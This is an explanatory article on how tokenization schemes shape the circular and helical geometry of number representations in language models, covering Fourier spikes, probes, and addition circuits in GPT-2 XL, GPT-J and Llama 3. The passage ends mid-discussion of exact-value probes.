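# How tokenizers shape the geometry of number representations in language models

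## How language models split numbers, and what circular and helical number codes are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network represents each piece as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers have found that the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on form regular shapes. Often the shape is a circle on which numbers with the same last digit sit together, or a helix, which combines several such circles with a straight line.

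A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into pieces before it reaches the network. Some tokenizers keep 347 as a single piece, while others split it into 3, 4 and 7. A model with the second kind of tokenizer has no stored vector for 347, so any shape that involves 347 has to form elsewhere in the network.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Researchers call the pieces tokens, and the list of all tokens a model can read or write is its vocabulary. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual way to build a vocabulary. A program starts from single characters, merges neighbouring pairs that occur often in a sample of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A number becomes a token if its string of digits is common enough, regardless of its arithmetic properties. Developers who want numbers split more regularly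 add a rule that separates or groups digits before the merging starts.

Each token's embedding is a vector stored in what *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) calls an embedding lookup table. The embedding does not change with where the token occurs, so in a model that reads digits one at a time, the 7 in "7 apples" and the 7 at the end of 347 enter the network as the same vector.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step at layer $l$ and token position $i$ as

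$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state. The term $a$ comes from attention, which takes in the hidden states at position $i$ and at earlier positions. The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on position $i$ alone. In 347, only attention can carry information about the 3 and the 4 to the final 7, and the hidden state at the 3 cannot contain anything about the digits to its right. Experimenters therefore usually read a multi-token number at its last token. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) notes that hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the same measuring tools work throughout the model.

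### Three ways of cutting a number

| Scheme | 347 | 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit tokenizer | 3 \| 4 \| 7 | 1 \| 2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5 \| 6 \| 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen 1.5 to 3, Phi-3 |
| Three-digit tokenizer | 347 | 123 \| 456 \| 7 or 1 \| 234 \| 567 | Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss, Trinity Large |
| GPT-2-style vocabulary | 347 | irregular, for instance 123 \| 45 \| 67 | GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Mamba-2.8B |

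A single-digit tokenizer has ten number tokens. A three-digit tokenizer has a thousand, one for each number from 0 to 999, and splits longer numbers into chunks. Some developers count the chunks from the left and others from the right, so 1234567 has two entries in that row.

The GPT-2-style vocabulary has no fixed rule for splitting digits. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 819 single-token numbers below 1000 in GPT-2 and 877 in Mamba-2.8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that every integer from 0 to 361 is a single token in GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, as is every integer from 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B. The number 347 is therefore a single token in both models. Finding the split for 1234567 requires running the tokenizer, and the split in the table only illustrates the kind of uneven result that merging can produce.

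Most of the assignments in the table rest on published vocabularies. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) looked up the largest integer that each of 19 model families stores as one token, and sorted the families into single-digit and multi-digit. This grouping is too coarse for questions about geometry because it puts GPT-2, which lacks tokens for some integers, with Llama 3, which has no such gaps. Fu and colleagues' counts distinguish the two, and show that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have a token for each of the 1000 integers from 0 to 999. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found the same complete set in Phi-4 and OLMo 2, as reported in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*.

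Both rules remain in use among newer open models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Roberts and colleagues find that gpt-oss shares its tokenizer with GPT-4o and GPT-5, so those closed models split numbers the same way. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes splitting numbers into chunks of three digits, counted from the right. Qwen's tokenizer, which stayed the same from version 1.5 to version 3, gives each digit a token.

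Anthropic does not publish the Claude tokenizer, but it offers a service that counts tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, used this service on a forty-digit number, sending the first digit, then the first two, and so on. For both Claude models tested, the count rose at digits 1, 4, 7 and every third digit after that, which is consistent with splitting the number into groups of three digits from the left. The evidence is indirect because Anthropic describes the counts as estimates and the token boundaries could in principle move as the string grows.

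These assignments make "Llama-style tokenizer" ambiguous. Llama 1 and 2 use one token per digit, while Llama 3 uses a single token for each number up to 999. Other families changed in the same way. Phi-3 splits every digit, whereas *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) notes that Phi-4 stores each identifier up to 999 as a single token. DeepSeek-Math-7B splits every digit, but DeepSeek-V3 does not. A family name alone therefore doesn't identify how a model tokenizes numbers, and papers often omit this information. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 state how the tested models tokenize numbers. Another 83 compare models that split every digit with models that don't, without mentioning the difference.

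*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the Mistral and Phi models it tested put a separate token for a leading space before the digits, so even 9 takes two tokens. A count of tokens per digit has to exclude this space token.

A model can depend heavily on how numbers were split into tokens during its training. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes an exact-arithmetic circuit built into the weights of Granite 4.2 3B, a current open model with number tokens of one to three digits. When the circuit wrote its results one digit at a time, the model solved 22 of 60 grade-school word problems, compared with 41 without the circuit. In 18 of the 19 problems lost, the circuit's arithmetic was correct, but the model made a mistake afterwards, when processing a string of single-digit tokens of a kind absent from its training. When the circuit wrote the same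 results in the usual chunks, the model solved 42 problems.

### Fourier spikes and probes

To look for repeating structure in a table of number embeddings, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n$ from 0 to $N-1$. Fu and colleagues compute

$$F(\nu) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{\cos(2\pi\nu n) - i\,\sin(2\pi\nu n)}{\sqrt{N}}\; e(n)$$

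Here $i$ is the square root of $-1$, and the frequency $\nu$ takes the values 0, $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on up to $(N-1)/N$. The cosine and sine together describe an arrow that makes one full turn every $1/\nu$ numbers. If the embeddings repeat with that period, the terms of the sum point the same way and add up. Otherwise they largely cancel. The squared length of $F(\nu)$ is the power at frequency $\nu$, and a Fourier spike at period $T$ means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is visibly higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

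A period matches one of the available frequencies exactly only if it divides $N$. With $N = 1000$, this holds for 2, 5, 10 and 100 but not for 3 or 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a set of 360 numbers for GPT-J because 360 has many divisors. The transform also works on hidden states, and they found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the output of GPT-J's first layer.

A spike measures how strongly something repeats. To test separately whether one can read a remainder off a single vector, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the number from the vector. For remainders, they usually use a linear probe with $T$ classes, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per class and picks the class with the largest sum. For 347, the correct class is 1 when $T$ is 2, 2 when $T$ is 5, and 7 when $T$ is 10. Mod-$T$ separability means that such a probe can correctly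 classify numbers it did not see in training. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike at period $T$ is necessary but not sufficient for mod-$T$ separability.

Raw accuracy misleads here, because guessing gets half the answers right for $T = 2$ and a tenth of them for $T = 10$. Cohen's kappa removes the difference:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 for chance accuracy and 1, or 100%, for perfect prediction. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 0.5 when the probe predicts the last digit, but only 0.1 when it predicts whether a number is odd or even. A negative kappa means that the probe did worse than guessing.

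Kadlčík and colleagues point out that a model has only one embedding vector for each number token, such as 42, which makes probing harder. This is manageable when a probe predicts a remainder, such as the last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10). A thousand number tokens include a hundred with each last digit, so some can be held back for testing. But a probe for the exact value must be tested on numbers it has no examples of, using a pattern learned from other numbers. To rule out that their probes could succeed on any data, they confirmed that the probes scored zero on shuffled embeddings.

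### Digit-wise circles and the generalized helix

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that hidden states contain one circle for each digit position. A digit $t$ sits on its circle at

$$\text{circle}_{10}(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

so each step from one digit to the next is 36 degrees, and 9 is next to 0. To find the circle for, say, the tens digit, they fit a matrix with two rows that sends each hidden state as close as possible to the point for its tens digit. The angle of the result then gives the predicted digit. Units and hundreds get matrices of their own.

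Kantamneni and Tegmark start from the value of the whole number. In their generalized helix, the hidden state for a number $a$ is

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The entry $a$ is the straight line, and each cosine and sine pair is a circle. The matrix $C$, which they fit by linear regression, places these nine coordinates in the much larger space of the hidden state. With a single circle this would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, the circles share one line.

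The researchers chose periods of 2, 5 and 10 because of the spikes in the Fourier spectrum. The case for 100 was weaker. Its component was large, but they were wary of low-frequency components and kept it partly because people write numbers in base 10. They fitted the helix on numbers from 0 to 99, then replaced the real vector in a running model with the fitted one and measured how far this restored the correct sum. A probe alone cannot show that a model uses the helix, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

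### The number 347 in both codes

The digit-wise code represents 347 as three angles. The hundreds digit 3 becomes 108 degrees, the tens digit 4 becomes 144 degrees and the units digit 7 becomes 252 degrees.

In the helix, 347 is a position on the line plus four angles. The period-2 angle is 180 degrees, as for every odd number. The period-5 angle is 144 degrees, which matches the tens-digit angle only by coincidence. The period-10 angle is 252 degrees, which matches the units-digit angle because a number's position within a cycle of ten is its units digit. The period-100 angle depends only on the last two digits, so it is 47 hundredths of a turn, or 169.2 degrees.

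That last angle is close to the tens-digit angle of 144 degrees, for a reason that simple algebra brings out. Write the last two digits as $10t + u$, where $t$ is the tens digit and $u$ the units digit. Then

$$\frac{360}{100}(10t + u) = 36t + 3.6u$$

The period-100 angle equals the tens-digit angle plus 3.6 degrees for each unit. For 347 this is 144 + 25.2 = 169.2.

| Number | Tens-digit angle | Period-100 angle |
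|---|---|---|
| 340 | 144° | 144° |
| 347 | 144° | 169.2° |
| 349 | 144° | 176.4° |
| 350 | 180° | 180° |

As we count up by ones, the tens digit stays at one point on its circle for ten numbers and then jumps to the next point, while the period-100 angle advances slightly with each number.

Standard measurements don't easily distinguish the two. Suppose a model contained a perfect period-100 circle and no digit circles. A probe of the kind Levy and Geva use could rotate the circle back by 16.2 degrees, half the largest offset caused by the units digit. Every number would then lie within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's proper place, and since neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, rounding would always give the right tens digit. A high score on tens digits therefore doesn't rule out a helix. A pure tens-digit circle can also be mistaken for a period-100 circle, because about 97% of the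 power in its Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 99 falls at period 100.

Interventions can be just as ambiguous. To test whether Llama 3 8B uses its digit circles, Levy and Geva rotated one by half a turn, which should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10. Applied to the tens digit of 347, this should give 397. Rotating a period-100 circle by half a turn adds 50 to the last two digits, which also gives 397.

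Finer tests would separate the codes:

- Hold the tens digit fixed and vary the units. A digit-wise code puts 340 through 349 on one spot in the tens plane, and a helix spreads them evenly over 32.4 degrees.
- Look for the leftover 3% of the power. A staircase of tens digits produces faint extra peaks near periods 11.1 and 9.1, which a smooth circle lacks.
- Try to add 3 to 347 by rotation alone, turning the period-10 circle by 108 degrees and the slower circle by 10.8. A helix arrives at 350. In a digit-wise code the units digit becomes 0 while the tens circle stops at 154.8 degrees, still nearest to 4, and the number reads 340 unless some other mechanism performs the carry.

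The numbers 347 and 447 have the same four helix angles, so the helix separates them only along its straight line. The digit-wise code gives the hundreds digit its own circle, where the two numbers are 36 degrees apart.

### What a table of ten digits can contain

The tokenizer limits where either code can exist. A single-digit tokenizer gives a model ten number embeddings, so $N = 10$ and the available frequencies are 0, 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10. Frequency 0 is only the average of the ten vectors. Because embeddings consist of real numbers, the frequencies $k/10$ and $(10-k)/10$ have equal power and describe the same wave. This leaves $k$ from 1 to 5, and the corresponding periods $10/k$ are 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2.

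The list of periods is complete, with no slower wave left out, because the transform turns ten vectors into ten coefficients that are enough to rebuild the vectors exactly. Even if the ten digits lay along a 32.4-degree arc of a larger circle, ten points could not show whether the arc closes, and the transform would still describe them with the same five periods.

In Mistral 7B, then, a period-100 circle can exist only in hidden states. For 347, it could first appear at the final 7, after attention has brought in the 4. Llama 3 doesn't have this restriction for numbers below 1000. Its embedding table has an entry for each of these thousand numbers, which allows every period of the form $1000/k$, including 100, 10, 5 and 2, so a full helix could be present before the first layer runs.

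Probes are also unreliable on a table this small. A linear probe can almost always separate ten points in a space of thousands of dimensions, however they are labeled, so high accuracy on the training examples is uninformative. A probe for last digits can't be tested on unseen examples either, because each of the ten classes has only one member. For models that read one digit at a time, a meaningful kappa for last digits has to be computed from the hidden states of longer numbers.

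## GPT-2-style vocabularies: many multi-digit tokens, with gaps

The early evidence for periodic number codes in pre-trained language models came from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and from GPT-J. In both models, 347 is one token, but some other three-digit numbers take two. Researchers avoided these gaps in the vocabulary by using only numbers below the first gap, which limits what their results can establish.

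### How merging leaves gaps

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. *Småprat* (2021), a paper on a Swedish dialogue model, breaks them down into 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. The bytes include the ten digits, so the tokenizer can always write a number digit by digit. Every longer number token comes from a merge. A token for 711 could come from 71 followed by 1, or from 7 followed by 11, but it is created only if one of those pairs becomes the most frequent remaining pair before all 50,000 merges are used. GPT-2 does not mix different classes of characters within a token, as *BloombergGPT* (2023) notes, so digits merge only with other digits.

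Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mapped which numbers have their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary, which is nearly the same as GPT-2's. For example, 710 has a token but 711 doesn't. Nearly all multiples of 10 have one, but they found no clear structure beyond that. The gaps also cause longer numbers to be split irregularly. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

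GPT-2's tokenizer has single tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1000. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives 520 as the largest number that GPT-2 XL's tokenizer can write as a single token, but given the total of 819, 520 can only be the end of the unbroken run that starts at 0. That run accounts for 521 tokens, and the other 298 are scattered between 521 and 999, covering about 62% of the numbers in that range. *GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 916 single-token numbers among the first 10,000 integers, which leaves 97 with four digits, most of them years between 1930 and 2020.

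GPT-J shares GPT-2's vocabulary, but its run stops at 361, probably because Kantamneni and Tegmark counted its number tokens "with a space". In vocabularies of this type, a string with a leading space is a separate entry from the same string without one, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes for Pythia's tokenizer. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore has two series of number tokens, with gaps in different places. Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition prompts seem to mix the two, because the first number follows a space and the second follows a plus sign. This causes no gaps below 100, where both series are complete. Pythia-6.9B has a different vocabulary, with 50,277 entries, and its run ends at 557.

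### What gaps do to a Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform requires vectors for evenly spaced numbers. GPT-2's 819 number tokens have gaps, and the obvious ways to correct for them distort the result.

One way to handle the gaps is to close up the list, so that the token after 520 takes position 521 whatever number it stands for. Up to 520, a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers also repeats every 10 positions. Beyond that point, each position covers about 1.6 numbers on average, so the pattern repeats unevenly, roughly every 6 positions, and its power spreads across many frequencies. The length of the closed-up list, 819, also isn't divisible by 2, 5 or 10, so none of these periods would match an available frequency exactly.

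Another repair is to put a vector of zeros wherever a token is missing, but this can create false peaks in the spectrum. There are 47 multiples of 10 between 521 and 999. If all of them have tokens, only 58% of the remaining numbers do, so the pattern of missing entries has a period of 10. Unless the embeddings average to zero, the transform turns that pattern into peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, which include the periods researchers look for. Subtracting the average embedding before filling in the zeros removes this particular artefact.

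The researchers took the safer option of ending their lists before the first gap. Zhou and colleagues used the numbers from 0 to 520 and waves of period $520/k$, where $k$ is a whole number. These include periods of exactly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but not 100, where the periods on either side are 104 and 86.7. With Kantamneni and Tegmark's 360 numbers, the periods on either side of 100 are 120 and 90.

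Even within an unbroken run, one number more or less can change the spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a period-2 peak in GPT-J with 360 numbers but not with 361, and they list this sensitivity as a limitation. Simple arithmetic suggests why. A wave of period $T$ belongs at position $N/T$ in the list of frequencies. If the nearest whole-number position is a distance $\delta$ away, the peak shrinks to about

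$$\frac{\sin \pi\delta}{\pi\delta}$$

of its full height. For $N = 361$ the positions are 36.1 for period 10, 72.2 for period 5 and 180.5 for period 2. The first two peaks keep about 98% and 94% of their height, while the period-2 peak falls exactly between two frequencies and keeps 64%. Losing a third of its height could hide a peak that stood only a little above its neighbours. The disappearance therefore says little about GPT-J.

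Cutting the list at 520 also avoids a selection problem. Tokens above 520 exist because their digit strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Any regularity among them is therefore a regularity of common numbers, and round numbers are over-represented. Fu and colleagues also found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the corpus frequencies of number tokens, without using a model. The counts that determine which tokens exist can thus also contribute to the spikes.

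Linear probes don't need evenly spaced numbers, so they can use all 819 tokens. Fu and colleagues' probes predict the last digit from GPT-2's embeddings almost perfectly. The surplus of round numbers barely inflates such a score. If all 100 multiples of 10 have tokens, a probe that always predicted 0 would be right about 12% of the time instead of 10%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.02.

### Addition in fine-tuned GPT-2 XL

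Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 XL on addition. Each example added two numbers from 0 to 260, in one of five phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93". The limit of 260 keeps every sum at or below 520, so the answer is always a single token. After training on 27,400 examples, the model answered 99.74% of the held-out test problems correctly.

The model's final output step turns a vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The researchers applied this step to the intermediate layers to see how the answer took shape. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the top-scoring number was often within 10 of the right sum but seldom exactly right. They then examined how each part of a layer changed the scores. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 (the layer's small per-position network) raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 made a contribution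 that varied across numbers with periods of 5 and 10.

Over the whole test set, the contributions of the last 15 layers had spikes near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The model's number embeddings had spikes near the same periods, as did those of several other pre-trained models over the same range. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on multiplication instead, a further spike appeared near 3.3. These five periods have the form $10/k$ and are the only ones that a table of ten digits allows. Any code for the last digit can produce them, whether or not it is circular.

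To test whether the model relies on these waves, the team filtered them out of the outputs of attention, the MLPs or both. They set the boundary between slow and fast waves at a period of 10.4. The table gives the accuracy after filtering, compared with 99.7% before.

| Filtered outputs | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
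| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors such as 10, 50 or 100, and the units digit stayed correct. Without fast waves in attention, the errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the sum, while attention mainly determines its remainder when divided by 2, 5 and 10. Another test supports this split. With only the period-2 wave left, the model still produced an answer of the correct parity 99.6% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it missed the exact answer in more than 96% of cases, but its guesses clustered around the correct answer.

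This is stronger evidence than a spectrum because removing the waves changes the model's answers. But it doesn't show how the model encodes the tens digit, because a circle of period 100 and any rough representation of size both fall on the low-frequency side of the cutoff, so the filter removes them together.

Zhou and colleagues also investigated where the fast waves come from. GPT-2 XL, trained on the addition problems from random weights, reached 94.44% accuracy. Its embeddings and outputs had no spikes, and its answers were never off by more than 2. A smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, also trained from random weights, reached only 53.95%. The researchers then gave the small model the embeddings of a pre-trained GPT-2, kept these fixed and trained everything else from random weights. The model learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy with all five random seeds.

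The embeddings thus contain something learned from ordinary text that makes addition easy to learn. The periodic part is a good candidate, but the transplant also carried over everything else in the embeddings, including any ordering by size. Transplanting the embeddings with only the periodic part filtered out would separate its effect from that of the rest.

Zhou and colleagues have weaker evidence for models whose internals they couldn't inspect. When GPT-J was prompted with four worked examples, 93% of its wrong sums were off by a multiple of 10. The figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for Google's PaLM 2, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these closed models use Fourier features too. PaLM 2's tokenizer could also explain its errors. Singh and Strouse list its predecessor, PaLM, as a model with one token per digit. A model that writes digits separately makes this kind of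 error whenever it gets the last digit right and an earlier one wrong, whether or not it uses Fourier features.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the released versions of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

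To fit the helix, they took the hidden state at the first number $a$ and reduced it to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted the straight line and up to four circles in that smaller space, then mapped the result back to the original number of dimensions.

They tested the fit by activation patching. Suppose the model reads 15 + 93, and the experimenter stores the hidden state at 15 after some layer. The model then reads a corrupted prompt with another first number, say 40 + 93. At the same layer, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at 40 with the helix's approximation of the stored one, and records how much the score for 108 rises:

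$$LD = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(a+b)$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts, using only problems the model could solve. Patching in the real hidden state shows how large the effect can normally get. They compared the helix with the first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. The helix and the polynomial also have nine coordinates each. For addition and five other tasks, the table gives each fit's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J as a percentage of the real hidden state's largest effect. A figure above 100% means the fit raised the score more than the real state did.

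| Task | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of $a$ on division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect, compared with 74% for PCA. The circles alone, without the line, recover 82%. The polynomial does badly, probably because a smooth curve with nine terms can't follow the last digit, which cycles through 0–9 ten times between 0 and 99.

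The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, and on division it does no better than the polynomial. The equation is the most informative case because its answer is $a$ itself. GPT-J only has to repeat a number it has just read, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors may have structure that the helix misses, and they limit their firm claim to addition.

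Several checks support that claim. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat PCA in patching tests on the remaining 20%. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no useful effect, so the form isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix's dimensions from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state. The fits also worked for the second number, and in Pythia and Llama.

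Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J combines the two numbers. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, after an earlier account of small networks trained on modular addition, because adding numbers corresponds to turning the hands of a clock:

1. GPT-J forms a helix for each number at that number's own token.
2. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
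3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. The third step remains partly unexplained. The obvious explanation is that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but the researchers couldn't isolate that computation.

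GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this. When it answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The final scores usually rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct sum also score highly. Failed carrying doesn't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since they weren't significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

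Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a preliminary explanation of why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Small errors in position are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers on a line, whereas a circle of period 10 places neighbours far apart.

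### The break at 100 and the choice of range

Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their study to numbers below 100 partly because sums up to 198 are single tokens in all three models, and partly because GPT-J's number representations change at 100. The first principal component of GPT-J's vectors after the first layer rises almost linearly over 0 to 99, but jumps sharply at 100 when the range is extended to 360. They infer that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space.

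Token boundaries can't explain this jump, because 99 and 100 are both single tokens in GPT-J. The model has to learn from context that 99 has two digits and 100 has three. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* examines jumps at 10 and 100 in other models.

The range matters most for the period-100 circle. A wave of period 100 completes exactly one turn between 0 and 99, so the fitted data can't show it repeating, and any slow bend in the vectors could be mistaken for it. The fit also can't cleanly separate the circle from the straight line, because the correlation between $a$ and $\sin(2\pi a/100)$ is −0.78 over this range. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that the fitted directions for these two were similar, while most other pairs were close to perpendicular. The spectrum over 360 numbers doesn't settle whether the circle is there, because it has no component with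 a period of exactly 100, and a trend or a jump at the number 100 also adds power to the slow components.

The slow component is still important to the models. When Kantamneni and Tegmark allowed a single circle in Pythia, period 100 was the best of their four candidates. When they allowed two, the best were 100 and 10. But the candidates included no other slow period, such as 90 or 120, so the comparison couldn't show that 100 is better than other slow periods.

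The sums give better support because they run from 0 to 198, which is nearly two turns of the slow circle. The researchers measured how the input to each of the 4,587 neurons that matter most for addition in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, varies with $a + b$. The most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. Two turns still give only a coarse estimate of the longest period, since the neighbouring periods over that range are about 199 and 66. A direct test would compare the vectors for input numbers on both sides of the break, to see whether 147 lies near 47 on the slow circle.

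Kantamneni and Tegmark also didn't compare the helix with Levy and Geva's digit-wise code. That code's tens-digit circle closely resembles a period-100 circle, so the helix fitting better than PCA and polynomials doesn't show which of the two codes is right. One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks favours the smooth period-100 circle. They fitted a line and a period-100 circle to all the numbers except those ending in 3, then projected the omitted numbers into the same space. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95. A pure tens-digit circle would have put 93 and 95 on the same spot, although the line in the fit could account for some of the difference.

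Gaps in the vocabulary don't affect these causal results, since every number from 0 to 99 has its own token in all three models. The results therefore don't cover the irregular range above 520 in GPT-2, where one number has an embedding and the next doesn't. Later support comes from models whose vocabularies have no gaps below 1000. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found wave-like number codes throughout the layers of Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 models. They also found that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, while probes fitted on ordinary sentences worked on both. Zhou and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only arithmetic prompts for their causal tests, so it is still unknown how GPT-2 and GPT-J use these codes in ordinary sentences.

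## Llama 3-style vocabularies: one token for every number up to 999

Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 have an embedding for every number from 0 to 999, so researchers can apply the Fourier transform to the whole range. With GPT-2, they had to stop at a number that lacked its own embedding.

The longer range also makes it easier to tell a period-100 circle from a slow trend. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the range used for GPT-J's helix, such a circle completes only one turn. Over 0 to 999 it completes ten, and the correlation between the number and the circle's sine coordinate shrinks from −0.78 to −0.08.

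A complete vocabulary also helps with probing, because it doesn't over-represent common and round numbers as GPT-2's does, and researchers can hold out any number for testing.

### Reading exact values from embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues used this setting to test whether an embedding contains the exact value of its number. They studied Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and compared four probes, where $x$ is the embedding:

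$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = a^T x + b$$

$$f_{\log}(x) = \exp(a^T x + b) - 1$$

$$f_{\sin}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^T (W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

$$f_{\text{bin}}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} B)^T (W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The linear and logarithmic probes each output one value, rounded to the nearest integer. The probes succeed only if the numbers lie along a line, evenly or logarithmically spaced, with very little noise. On a scale from 0 to 999, an error of more than half a unit gives the wrong answer.

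The sinusoidal and binary probes instead score every candidate number and choose the one with the highest score. In the sinusoidal probe, $S$ is a fixed table of the values of many sine and cosine waves at each integer. The learned matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps each candidate's wave values to the same 100 dimensions. A candidate scores highly if its vector matches the reduced embedding. The binary probe works the same way, but its table $B$ contains each integer's binary digits.

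The fixed table allows the probe to identify a number missing from its training data. If 347 is missing, its wave values are still in $S$, and the probe has learned from other numbers how wave values relate to embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups of 50, tested on one group at a time and trained on the rest. In testing, the probe had to choose among all 1000 numbers, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

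The sinusoidal probe consistently did best, with near-perfect accuracy on almost every model and OLMo 2 32B as the clear exception. In Llama 3 1B it misread only four numbers, 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%. This result shows that earlier linear probes recovered exact values poorly because of limitations in the probes, not in the embeddings. The embeddings may still contain a linear component. The generalized helix includes one, although in GPT-J that component alone was too imprecise for correct addition.

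The result also leaves open how simple the wave pattern is. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ can mix many waves in each of the 100 dimensions, the probe could succeed without a few clean circles. Štefánik and colleagues later built a stricter version, in which dimension $j$ must follow a single wave across the numbers $n$:

$$s_j(n) = A_j \sin(\phi_j + \omega_j n)$$

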